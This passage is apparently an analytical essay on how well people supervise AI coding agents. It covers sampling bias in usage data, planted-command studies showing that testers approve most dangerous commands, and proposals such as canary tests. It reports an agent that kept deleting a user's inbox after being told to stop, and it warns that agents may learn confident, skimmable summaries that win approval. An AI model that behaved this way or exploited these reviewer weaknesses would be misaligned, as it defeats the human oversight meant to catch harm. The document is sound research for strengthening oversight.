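A rate that is too low still leaves the missing organisations unmeasured, though it may look like a safe error for a safety case. An agent at a bank could do far more damage than one working on a hobby project, and the bank's sessions are among the least likely to appear in a usage study. Anthropic says it offers zero-retention contracts, under which it doesn't keep a customer's prompts and outputs, for eligible APIs, Claude Code accessed through the API and Claude Code on Enterprise plans. From June 9, 2026, it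 required even organisations with these contracts to accept data retention to use Fable 5, a more capable model.

Many regulated companies found that difficult. In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced that customers could instead store the activity data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems scan the data for misuse and send any warnings to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to review them. The company had discussed the design with a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank classed as globally systemically important. OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier, according to The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models*. Scans for misuse don't produce a supervision rate, so as more large customers keep their own records, providers may know less about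 how those customers supervise agents.

### Tool calls, sessions and new users

The result also depends on what the provider samples. Anthropic drew the API sample for its February study from individual tool calls, so an agent that makes 500 calls has 50 times the weight of one that makes 10. The sample therefore overrepresents long jobs, such as software work with many file edits.

Suppose there are 100 sessions. Ninety have ten calls each, and a human is involved in 90 percent of those calls. The other ten have 500 calls each, and a human is involved in 40 percent. Human involvement is then 85 percent when averaged over sessions, but only 48 percent when averaged over calls. Both figures are correct, but the average over calls is the one to use for claims about harmful actions, since each call could do damage. Claims about how people usually work should use an average over sessions or users.

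Calls from the same agent also tend to be alike, so a sample of them is less informative than the same number of independent calls. If Anthropic's 998,481 calls included 100 from each customer, and each customer's calls either all had a human involved or all had none, the sample would be equivalent to only about 10,000 independent calls. The margin of error on the 73 percent figure would grow from about 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points.

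Growth in the number of users, such as the doubling at Claude Code in early 2026, can produce a trend even if no one changes their habits. In the February study, newer users used full auto-approve in roughly 20 percent of sessions and the most experienced users in 40 percent. If newer users' share of sessions grew from zero to half, the overall rate would fall from 40 to 30 percent. Even if the experienced users' rate rose to 46 percent, the overall rate would still fall, to 33 percent.

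Reporting figures separately for each level of experience removes most of this problem, and Anthropic did this for auto-approval. Following the same users over time would be better because it would also show whether permissive users are simply the ones who stay, but it would make individuals easier to identify. Each study in the pilot used its own random sample, and Anthropic says it would revisit its privacy threat model before supporting research that follows users over time.

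### The range of possible rates

Even with no assumption about the missing sessions, the data put limits on the true rate. Let c be the coverage, the share of all relevant sessions that the data include, and let p be the supervised share of those sessions. At one extreme, nobody supervises any of the missing sessions, and at the other, people supervise all of them:

c × p ≤ true rate ≤ c × p + (1 − c)

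If the data cover 30 percent of all sessions, and 80 percent of those are supervised, the true rate across all sessions could be anywhere from 24 to 94 percent. The width of this range always equals the share of sessions missing, here 70 points, however many sessions the data include. With 90 percent coverage, the range would be 72 to 82 percent.

A company can narrow the range by defending an assumption about the missing sessions. If it can show that people supervise between 50 and 90 percent of them, the overall rate must be between 59 and 87 percent. If a safety case requires an overall rate of at least 75 percent, people must supervise at least 73 percent of the missing sessions. Reviewers can then ask whether that is believable for the customers whose sessions are missing.

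Estimating the review rate r of dangerous actions depends on how many of those actions the data cover, and that share may be much lower than the share of sessions covered. If the data include 30 percent of sessions but only 5 percent of dangerous actions, and people reviewed 80 percent of the dangerous actions in the data, r could be anything from 4 to 99 percent.

### Why a larger sample may not help

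The range covers every possibility, including extreme ones. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives a formula for the actual error of an average:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population in the data, and σ is the standard deviation of the measured quantity across the whole population. For a yes-or-no quantity such as "supervised", σ is at most 0.5. ρ (rho) is the correlation between being in the data and being supervised. If supervised sessions are more likely to enter the data, ρ is positive and the published rate is too high.

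The sample average minus the population average equals the covariance between inclusion and the measured quantity, divided by f. This covariance is their correlation multiplied by their standard deviations, which are √(f(1 − f)) for inclusion and σ for the measured quantity. Substituting this product for the covariance gives the formula. It holds for any sample, random or not, as long as the recorded values are correct, so it does not account for classifier errors.

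If the data contain 250,000 of 10 million sessions, with ρ = 0.01 and σ = 0.45, then f is 0.025, √((1 − f)/f) is about 6.24, and the error is 2.8 percentage points. A random sample of about 256 sessions would typically have the same error. The usual margin of error for 250,000 sessions would be less than 0.2 points, so the published figure would be wrong by many times its stated margin.

In this example, with a true supervision rate of about 72 percent, a correlation of 0.01 arises if supervised sessions are only about 15 percent more likely to enter the sample than unsupervised ones. Differences in who consents to share data could easily produce a gap of that size.

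Doubling the sample wouldn't reduce the error if the extra sessions came from the same consenting users. In the formula, a rise in ρ from 0.010 to 0.014 would offset the rise in f, so the error would stay at 2.8 points. The company has to reach different users to reduce it.

Meng's example is the 2016 US presidential election, for which survey data suggested a correlation ρ of about −0.005 for people reporting a vote for Donald Trump. Even with a correlation that small, answers from 1 percent of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would be no more accurate than those from a random sample of about 400.

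### The vaccine surveys of 2021

Calculating ρ requires the true rate, which is usually what a researcher wants to find out. COVID-19 vaccination was a rare exception, because US health authorities counted the doses. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, *Nature*, 2021) compared three surveys with the official count of adults who had received a first dose.

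| Survey | Typical number of responses | Overestimate in May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 every two weeks | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 a week | 4 points |

By the end of May, a Facebook survey put vaccine uptake at 70 percent when the official figure was 53 percent, according to Harvard Gazette's *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox, Harvard researchers say* (2021). In April, a random sample of fewer than ten people would have been as accurate as the survey's 250,000 weekly responses.

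If a company's supervision rate is biased, its trend may be misleading too, as happened with the vaccine surveys. The errors of the two large surveys were only a few points in January but grew from month to month, so both surveys exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising. Errors can also change direction. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys with a benchmark and found that seven of the eight early ones underestimated vaccination. Over the whole period, 29 surveys had statistically significant errors, and 24 of those were too high.

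Small surveys are not automatically better. Two of three other small or medium-sized online surveys that Bradley and colleagues checked also missed the official figure. The polling company behind Axios–Ipsos recruited more carefully, drawing its panel from a random sample of postal addresses and supplying tablets and internet access to members who had none at home. The equivalent for usage data would be a deliberate effort to include customers whose records the provider doesn't normally receive.

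### Developers who declined to work without AI

Random assignment can help experiments avoid some selection effects, but only among people who agree to take part. METR (2026) ran into this problem when it tried to measure how much AI speeds up experienced open-source developers. Starting in August 2025, 57 developers submitted tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task.

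More and more developers refused to join METR's later study because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Among those who did join, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another finished none of the tasks that METR required to be done without AI. Lower pay probably contributed, since METR had cut it from $150 to $50 an hour after its first study.

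METR estimated that AI cut the time for a task by 18 percent for the ten developers who had also taken part in that first study, and by 4 percent for the 47 new recruits. Both margins of error included a possible slowdown. METR believes the true benefit was probably larger, because the people and tasks with the most to gain were missing, but it regards the data as only very weak evidence of the benefit's size.

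An experiment on human oversight could fail in the same way. If researchers required participants to approve every action in Manual mode, the people who most dislike prompts would drop out first. They may also be the ones who approve commands without reading them. If so, the remaining participants would catch a larger share of dangerous commands than typical users would, and the safety case would overestimate the catch rate c.

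METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with better pay, and fixed tasks instead of the developers' own. It could also assign each person to work either always with AI or always without it. That would stop people from holding back particular tasks, but it would give those who dislike working without AI even more reason not to take part.

### Flagged sessions in manual and auto mode

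Selection effects also complicate Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions, in which serious unrequested harm appeared in 6.3 percent of manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of auto mode sessions. The sessions came only from accounts that had opted in to data use, so customers who had not opted in are missing. Anthropic found a gap at every level of severity, so the result is unlikely to depend on its threshold for serious harm.

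The more important selection happened when people chose a mode. Auto mode began as an optional Anthropic research preview on the Team plan and was still optional in May and June 2026, when the flagged sessions took place. Most people in auto mode had therefore turned it on themselves or worked for a company that had. Their tasks may have differed from those of people who stayed in Manual.

Suppose that, in both manual and auto mode, serious harm occurs in 8 percent of flagged sessions on live systems and 1 percent of other flagged sessions. If 76 percent of the flagged manual sessions but only 20 percent of the flagged auto mode sessions involved live systems, the overall rates of serious harm would be 6.3 and 2.4 percent, as Anthropic reported, even though the mode made no difference. A gap this large in the use of live systems is unlikely, but some gap in this direction is plausible because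 Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure, and anyone who follows that advice will do more of their riskiest work in manual mode.

The bias could also be in the opposite direction, because people use auto mode for longer tasks, which give an agent more opportunities to cause harm. If so, auto mode's real advantage would be larger than it appears in the figures.

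Anthropic could have separated the effect of the mode from the effect of users' choices by first introducing the new default to a random half of eligible accounts. It could then have compared serious harm across all sessions in the two halves, whichever mode people used. With enough accounts, the two halves would have had similar users and tasks, so a difference in harm could be attributed to the default. Enterprise customers and cloud services received the default later than individual subscribers, but these groups differ in too many other ways for that comparison to replace a random split.

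### The dispute over telemetry in Go

The programming language Go offers a precedent for collecting a little information from many people. In February 2023, Russ Cox of Google's Go team proposed in *Transparent Telemetry for Open-Source Projects* (Cox, 2023) that Go's programming tools collect usage data by default. Each installation would keep weekly totals of selected events on the user's own computer. A random sample of installations would send some totals to Google without any identifier, and Google would publish every report.

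*The Design of Transparent Telemetry* (Cox, 2023), written about the Go programming language, defends collection by default on the grounds that few people change their settings. If users have to switch telemetry on, the data come mostly from power users who know the system well. About 16,000 randomly selected reports would be enough to estimate a percentage to within one point at 99 percent confidence, however many people used Go. With two million installations, each would send less than one report a year on average.

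Many users objected to making Go's telemetry opt-out. In Cox's thread *Go and telemetry* (2023), one called opt-out "a non-starter" although he liked most of the design. A participant in Go's public discussion argued that informed consent could justify a system even if it provided only a tenth of the value. Another suggested, as a compromise, that the software keep reminding undecided users that they could turn telemetry on. Within weeks, Cox changed the design to opt-in.

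His prediction about participation proved right. The Go Blog's *Telemetry in Go 1.23 and beyond* reports that only around 100 people enabled uploading after the first release in October 2023, and that the Go team received almost no data from Windows. The team then showed an invitation to a random 5 percent of people using Go in VS Code, a popular code editor. This raised participation to about 1,800 a week, but the sample now contained too many VS Code users. The team planned to extend the invitation to other editors.

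If those 1,800 people had been a random sample, the margin of error at 99 percent confidence would have been about 3 points. But the invitation was random only among VS Code users, and each person decided whether to accept. The data still exposed many real bugs that nobody had reported, because a biased sample can show that something happens, but not how often. Similarly, one serious unsupervised action in an opt-in sample would disprove a claim that people review every consequential action.

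In November 2026, the official Go telemetry was still opt-in. Microsoft (2025) chose opt-out telemetry for its own version of Go, so users of closely related tools now have different defaults.

### Ways to reduce the gap

Cox's design would suit some questions about agents. Each installation could count how many shell commands the user approved, rejected or allowed in advance, and a random sample of installations could report the totals without any code or conversation. Customers who hold their own data could run the same count in their cloud accounts and return only the totals. These counts reveal so little about anyone that there is a good case for collecting them by default, with clear notice and an easy way to opt out. That argument doesn't extend to transcripts, for which providers should continue to ask for consent.

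Even minimal counts miss some machines and rare events. Go's telemetry waits at least a week before reporting, to give users time to opt out, so it never counts machines that exist for only a few hours. Agents often run on such temporary machines, where a person is least likely to be watching. Rare events also need larger samples. If one installation in 1,000 had an unsupervised irreversible action in a given week, only about 16 of 16,000 reports would include one. For rare events, Cox allowed for raising the reporting rate to as much as 10 percent of installations.

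If researchers need whole sessions, a provider could invite randomly selected users across every plan to take part, and pay them. This works only if most accept. If 60 percent accept and 80 percent of their sessions are supervised, the supervised share of all invited users' sessions could still be anywhere from 48 to 88 percent, assuming everyone has the same number of sessions. The provider should therefore report how many people declined. If its ordinary metrics include both groups, it could also compare the permission settings of those who accepted with those of everyone invited.

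Weighting takes less work because it uses data the provider already has. Suppose newcomers supervise 85 percent of their sessions and experienced users 60 percent. If newcomers account for three quarters of the sampled sessions but only half of all sessions, the unweighted supervision rate is 79 percent. Weighting each group by its share of all sessions lowers the rate to 72.5 percent.

Weighting assumes that the people in the sample resemble the missing people of the same group, and that assumption failed for the vaccine surveys. The Census survey weighted its results by education and race but still overestimated vaccine uptake by more than ten points in late May. Bradley and colleagues applied the Facebook survey's age and gender weights to the Axios–Ipsos data. The reweighted poll was about 2 points too high in March, compared with 11 for the Facebook survey, so recruitment mattered more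 than the choice of weights.

Weighting cannot correct for a group with no data, such as Enterprise sessions, which were absent from METR's sample. If consumer plans accounted for 60 percent of all sessions and people supervised 75 percent of those after weighting, with no data on the rest, the overall rate could be anywhere from 45 to 85 percent. A safety case should include that range next to the 75 percent, along with the coverage and any assumption its author uses to narrow the range. If the range is too wide to support the claim, the author can limit the claim to consumer plans.

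## Whether recorded activity means effective oversight

Even complete records from every customer would not show what share of dangerous actions people catch. To measure that share, a researcher has to know which actions are dangerous, and the simplest way to know is to plant them.

### A planted command among routine prompts

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it ran nothing harmful, because only the text had changed.

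The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. The auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic also published how often one caught what the other missed, and the remaining cells of the table can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
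| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers caught only six (5 percent) of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. They would have caught about 16 if their misses had been independent of the classifier's. Adding human review to the classifier would have raised the catch rate from 89.0 to 89.6 percent, so a human reviewer added almost nothing as a second check in this test.

Testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but the later commands may also have gone to less careful testers. Anthropic does not say how the vendor decided when a dangerous command would appear. If it appeared after a fixed number of minutes, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts would have been the ones who answered fastest, and they may have been careless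 from the start.

With this many testers, the margin of error on the 13.6 percent is only about two percentage points. It is less clear whether the result applies to developers at work. The testers had no code of their own to lose and may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could do damage. Developers on a live system have more reason to read the commands. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful, and the planted commands were blatant.

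Because each tester saw only one planted command, the result also can't show how the catch rate varies between people. If one tester in seven reads every prompt, a company could greatly improve its oversight by assigning reviews to those people. That wouldn't work if every tester instead reads one prompt in seven.

Anthropic used the study to justify its new default but did not publish how often the testers or the classifier in the study rejected harmless commands. A catch rate is hard to judge without that figure, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every threat. The classifier's catch rate also depends on which commands it reviews. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), which proposes a different approval system, cites an Anthropic figure that the classifier missed 17 percent of real overeager actions. Even at that miss rate, the classifier would catch a far larger share than the testers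 did.

### Why people score higher in games

People did much better in a public browser game in which they approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analysed more than 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions. The average player caught 66 percent of the threats.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people without a software background supervise a simulated day of 18 everyday actions, such as purchases and emails. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided on each action separately let through 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they saw and blocked the rest, about 60 percent.

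| Study | Reviewers | Dangerous or unrequested actions | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Paid testers | One per session | 13.6 percent |
| Wauters | Players of a public game | About 34 percent of commands | 66 percent |
| Yan | People without a software background | 39 percent of actions | 60 percent |

The studies used different people and different actions, but the frequency of threats probably explains much of the gap. Suppose two thirds of dangerous commands and one fifth of harmless ones look suspicious to a reviewer. When 34 percent of commands are threats, as in the game, a suspicious-looking command is a threat 63 percent of the time, so denying it makes sense. When ten commands in a million are dangerous, a suspicious-looking command is a threat about once in 30,000 times. A developer who has learned this from experience will approve it, so the catch rate falls even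 though the reviewer is just as able to tell dangerous commands from harmless ones.

Players of the game also knew that they were looking for threats, and many who caught them blocked safe commands too. About 35 percent of players caught every threat, but only 21 percent did so while blocking at most a fifth of the safe commands. Players blocked a routine command for clearing old build files 45 percent of the time.

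The game is more useful for comparing kinds of danger. Players missed 12 percent of blatantly destructive commands but 35 percent of those that went beyond the task, for instance to read stored passwords. The command they missed most often was "npm run analyze", which runs whatever script the project has stored under that name. Here the script sent data to an outside server, and 65 percent of players approved it even though the game displayed its contents just above the prompt. A log showing that the software displayed something is therefore poor evidence that a person read it.

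In Yan's study, reducing the number of prompts did not improve decisions, although it could have left people more attention for each one. One group first set standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. This cut the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11. But the group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, and then approved most of the unrequested actions when asked. It blocked 20 percentage points fewer of them than the group that was asked to approve every action. This shows that a lower prompt count is not itself evidence of better decisions. It doesn't show that fewer prompts cause worse ones, because the two groups' prompts differed in more than number.

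### Checks that miss the fault

Developers do much of their supervision after the agent has finished, by checking its work. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) examined how well people do this. It distinguishes three kinds of oversight: perceived oversight, which is how carefully people believe they checked; behavioural oversight, which is the checking an observer can see; and effective oversight, which the study measured by whether people found and fixed a planted defect.

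In their experiment, 36 people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that made the required tests fail in two, and had a silent defect that the tests did not detect in the other two. The researchers told participants that passing the tests did not guarantee correct code. The table shows what happened in the 71 silent-defect tasks with usable results.

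| What participants did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Made at least one check beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways, bringing the total to 28. An activity log would show extra checking in 92 percent of these tasks, but oversight was effective in 39 percent. Many of the checks could not have found the fault. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would never reveal this error, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

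Asking people how confident they are would not reliably show whether their oversight was effective. Participants gave a confidence rating of 4 or 5 out of 5 to 34 of the 43 solutions that still contained a silent defect. Skill mattered more, with advanced programmers fixing 57 percent of the silent defects and beginners 17 percent, although the groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

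These were short exercises with low stakes, and the catch rate ranged from 8 to 75 percent depending on the defect, so 39 percent is not a general estimate. But the pattern agrees with the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, who found that professional developers treat passing tests as proof of correct code, skim the agent's summaries, and assume that an agent which presented a good plan has followed it. Some also defer to the agent in areas they don't know well. One developer, who had learned Go within the past month, reviewed every line of a feature written in it, found that "they looked legit", and shipped it. This was a thorough review by any measure of activity, but it is unclear how many faults a newcomer to the language could have recognised.

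Developers who carefully review an agent's code may also approve its actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully review most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent often approve at least one type of action, such as accessing the internet or reading sensitive files, without close review. The share among the other developers was 67 percent, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance. Code review can miss harmful actions, because a command can leak a password without leaving a trace in the code.

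Wu and colleagues also found that developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70 percent, compared with 43 percent of those who did not). People who use agents heavily may both hear of more problems and approve more actions without close review, but the association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The percentages are rough because the sample was not representative and developers described their own habits. The true shares could well be higher, since people rarely exaggerate their carelessness.

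### Whether supervision wears down the supervisor

A catch rate can also fall over months. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". To catch a rare mistake, a supervisor needs to be alert and have a working knowledge of the task. People who delegate the task get less practice at it, and an agent that is usually right gives them little reason to stay alert. As the agent improves, its supervisor becomes less prepared for its failures. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial control systems in 1983 and called it the irony of automation.

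Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make the problem worse. If a developer trains an agent to earn approvals, and tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, the agent will learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim, and a rising approval rate would then be a sign that oversight was failing.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent in the middle of a plan asks for authority to act, and the person has to keep track of that plan. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these are necessary, but point out that explanations can be wrong or increase unwarranted trust, and that they require attention, which is already scarce.

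The mechanism is plausible, but there is still little evidence that it operates in people who supervise agents. Mitchell and colleagues rely mostly on research into older automation, studies of chatbots and developers' own accounts. The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues is consistent with parts of the argument. Participants caught half of the silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. This suggests that alertness fades quickly, though the comparison involved very few people. The catch rate also rose from 28 percent in the first round to 51 percent in the second, after participants had seen their results. They may simply have learned to expect traps, but at least some lapses seem quickly reversible.

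Only a study that tests the same people repeatedly over many months could show whether their skills decline. Until someone runs one, a safety case should treat a catch rate as valid for a limited time, just as an approval rate from an old version of the software goes out of date.

### Two explanations for more interruptions

Experienced Claude Code users interrupt in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for new users. As Anthropic acknowledges, the higher rate could reflect either active monitoring or harder tasks. An agent probably makes more mistakes on harder tasks, so the same level of attention would produce more interruptions. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* instead concluded from the figures that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

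The interruption rate combines three quantities. Let e be the share of turns in which the agent makes a serious mistake, h the share of those turns that the user interrupts, and u the share of other turns that the user interrupts. Then:

interruption rate = e × h + (1 − e) × u

Suppose an agent makes mistakes in 10 percent of turns, and users interrupt 30 percent of those turns and 2.2 percent of the rest. They would then interrupt about 5 percent of all turns. That rate would rise to about 9 percent if users became far better at stopping mistakes and interrupted 70 percent of the turns that contained them. It would also rise to about 9 percent if users stopped the same share of mistakes but the agent made them in 24 percent of turns, although oversight would not have improved.

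To separate the explanations, a provider needs to estimate h. It could draw a random sample of turns, remove any sign of whether the user interrupted, and have graders mark the turns with serious mistakes. For each level of task difficulty, it could then calculate the share of these marked turns that new and experienced users interrupted. If h rises with experience, experienced users are monitoring better. If h is flat and e rises, harder work explains the trend.

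The timing of interruptions would also help. A user who stops the agent before a bad command takes effect must have been watching, but one who interrupts after an error message appears may have been reacting to the message.

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, show how to label the cause of an objection. They took real coding sessions in which a user later objected, traced each objection to the agent decision that caused it, and marked the evidence that was available beforehand. After a double review, human reviewers agreed on 93 of 100 sessions. These sessions alone can't be used to calculate h, because they all contain an objection and h also depends on mistakes nobody noticed. To calculate it, a provider would have to label turns without objections in the same way.

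Users could supply some of the labels. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission systems let people distinguish between denying a single action and ruling out a whole approach. If the prompt also offered "this is dangerous" as a reason, the log would separate denials based on safety from those based on preference. Most interventions are probably based on preference. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 percent of developers said they intervene because the agent misunderstood the task, compared with 34 percent who said they intervene because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

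### Monitoring in place of approval

Anthropic argues against rules that would make people approve every action, because they create friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits". Its later experiment strengthens this argument, since people approved 86 percent of blatantly dangerous commands. Someone who doesn't have to answer approval prompts can pay attention to the overall direction of the work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites several systems in which a person reviews and steers the agent's work, and reports that they performed better than fully autonomous ones, though better task performance doesn't show that they prevented harm.

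Monitoring works only if somebody is watching, so the weakness of approvals does not show that monitoring is effective. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57 percent of developers said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed, but the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely did so. Developers who granted more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, and they were no more likely to use other safeguards, such as restricting the agent's access.

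An interruption may also come too late. A permission prompt blocks the action until someone answers, whereas someone monitoring the agent has to notice and react while it keeps working. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to.

Monitoring is therefore a reasonable substitute for approval only when a person can undo the action. Many developers seem to want a similar division. In the survey, 65 percent wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code. Like a safety case that relies on approvals, one that relies on monitoring needs a measured catch rate.

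### Why the published figures don't multiply

The residual-harm formula needs the share of dangerous actions that people review and the share of those that they catch. Two published figures look as if they would fit. Anthropic estimated that 73 percent of tool calls on its API had a human involved, and its testers caught 13.6 percent of dangerous commands:

0.73 × 0.136 ≈ 0.10

The figure of about 10 percent for the share of an agent's dangerous actions that people stop is an illustration, not an estimate. It shows that a reassuring figure for human involvement can shrink once it includes the rate at which people catch such actions.

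The 73 percent figure covers all tool calls, most of them harmless, by other companies' agents, and is probably too high. It also includes any human involvement, even by a person who gave instructions and then left. The 13.6 percent figure comes from paid testers who had a prompt in front of them. Nobody has shown that people review dangerous API calls at the average rate, or that the customers' reviewers are as inattentive as the testers. Multiplying the two percentages also leaves out anyone who finds the damage later and repairs it in time.

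Multiplying the average review rate by the average catch rate can give the wrong result even when both come from the same deployments. Suppose half of all dangerous actions occur at companies where people review 90 percent of them and catch 5 percent of those, because they click through almost everything. The other half occur at companies where people review 30 percent and catch 60 percent of those. The average review rate is 60 percent and the average catch rate is 32.5 percent, so the formula estimates that people stop 19.5 percent of dangerous actions. But they stop 4.5 percent at the first group of companies and 18 percent at the second, or about 11 percent overall. The formula works only if the catch rate is calculated across all the dangerous actions that people reviewed.

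### Planted tests in live use

A provider could measure the catch rate among its real users by repeating Anthropic's experiment in the product. Airports already test screeners this way, using software that adds images of weapons to X-ray pictures of real luggage and records whether the screener reports them. Mitchell and colleagues propose the same for agents and call the planted items canaries. The product would occasionally replace the text of a permission prompt with a dangerous command, run nothing if the user approved it, and reveal the test immediately afterwards.

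The tests have to be rare, because people who expect threats catch more of them. Suppose 20,000 users each answer 50 prompts a day and the provider alters one prompt in 5,000. Each person would see a test about once in 100 working days. The provider would still collect 4,000 results in 20 working days, enough to measure a catch rate near 14 percent to within about one point. If ten commands in a million are dangerous, planted dangers would still be 20 times as common as real ones, so the measured catch rate might be somewhat too high.

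The mix of commands matters as much as their number. At the miss rates from Wauters's game, people would catch 86 percent of a set of tests that was 90 percent blatant destruction and 10 percent attempts to read credentials. They would catch only 67 percent if those proportions were reversed. A provider should therefore publish results for each type of danger, and a safety case should weight them by how likely its agent is to pose each one.

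In auto mode, users see few ordinary prompts, so a test is useful when the classifier has blocked an action and the agent asks the user to allow it. Testing how users review finished work requires planting defects in code, as Dissanayake and colleagues did in their experiment. This is riskier because a defect that nobody notices could reach customers, so the software would have to remove it before the developer could save or publish the change.

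### Calibrating ordinary activity

Planted tests can also show which signals already in the logs predict whether users catch bad commands. For each test, the provider would record how the user handled the previous 20 prompts, including how long each took and whether the user opened the proposed changes. Suppose users who typically answered within two seconds catch 5 percent of planted commands and slower users catch 25 percent. If fast users answer 60 percent of all prompts, the overall catch rate is 13 percent. If their share later grows to 80 percent, the provider can estimate that the rate has dropped to 9 percent without waiting for new tests. It would still need occasional new tests, because the link between speed and catches could change.

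There is some evidence that these signals are related to effective oversight. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks in which they fixed a silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they did not. They also spent a larger share of the time not typing when they fixed the defect. Part of the extra time probably went on the repair, so the longer time may partly be a result of catching the defect. Neither the amount of typing and mouse movement nor heart rate distinguished the two groups of tasks. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspect the lines an agent has changed were less likely to approve several dangerous types of action, including destructive commands, without close review.

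Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching whether review times shrink while approval rates stay the same, or fail to grow as the agent's work becomes more complex. They also suggest tracking whether people ask for more information when the stakes rise, which could help identify reviewers who have stopped asking questions and may no longer be reviewing the work.

Logs can also show when a user later reverses an action they approved. If a user restores files an hour after approving the command that deleted them, the approval was probably a mistake. Reversals can therefore identify some of the dangerous actions that users approved and show how long people took to repair the damage. They don't reveal harm that nobody noticed or could undo. Many are also changes of mind unrelated to danger, so a grader would have to sort a sample by cause.

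All of these methods have drawbacks for the people being observed. Planted tests briefly deceive users, and a convincing one could lead a developer to shut down a system or wake a security team. A developer who has seen several may also dismiss a real threat as another test. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that recording what people open and how long they read is a form of workplace surveillance, and an employer could use the records to judge performance. They also warn of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its value once it becomes a target. If employees know that fast approvals count against them, they can wait ten seconds before clicking without reading anything.

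A provider can reduce these drawbacks by asking users to consent to occasional unannounced tests, although those who agree may be more careful than those who refuse. The software could show each result only to the user concerned and send the provider only totals. An organisation could then no longer respond to missed canaries by giving the reviewer a break, a different task or more training, which is one of the uses Mitchell and colleagues have in mind. But a safety case depends only on how often reviewers as a group catch dangerous actions, and the provider can publish that rate without identifying who missed them.

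## The company's interest in its own results

A provider that planted dangerous commands in its own product would also choose the commands, analyse the responses and decide whether to publish the catch rate. Every company that studies how people supervise its agents makes similar choices and benefits from a reassuring result. Through these choices, it can influence the result considerably without falsifying anything.

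### Choices that shape a figure

The table lists six choices in Anthropic's February 2026 study of autonomy, each with an alternative that Anthropic could also have defended.

| Choice | What Anthropic did | An alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Asked how much autonomy people grant agents | Ask how many harmful actions people stop |
| Definition of oversight | Being in a position to intervene | Noticing harm and stopping it in time |
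| Time window | Led with the growth in the longest turns up to early January | Lead with the whole period, including the later decline |
| Classifier | Counted human involvement of any kind | Count only calls that a person approved or directed |
| Publication | Gave separate figures for human involvement and irreversible actions | Give human involvement among irreversible actions |
| Framing | Took more interruptions as a sign of active monitoring | Take them as a sign of harder tasks |

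Anthropic disclosed some of what the alternatives would have emphasised, including the later decline in the longest turns and the possible effect of harder tasks. But the summary of the turn-length finding includes only the near-doubling, so anyone who reads only the summary will miss the decline.

Anthropic also interpreted interventions flexibly. It took the rise in interventions among experienced customers as a sign of active monitoring, and the fall among its own staff as a sign of a better agent. Since it can interpret either change favorably, the company needs to say beforehand what result it would consider unfavorable.

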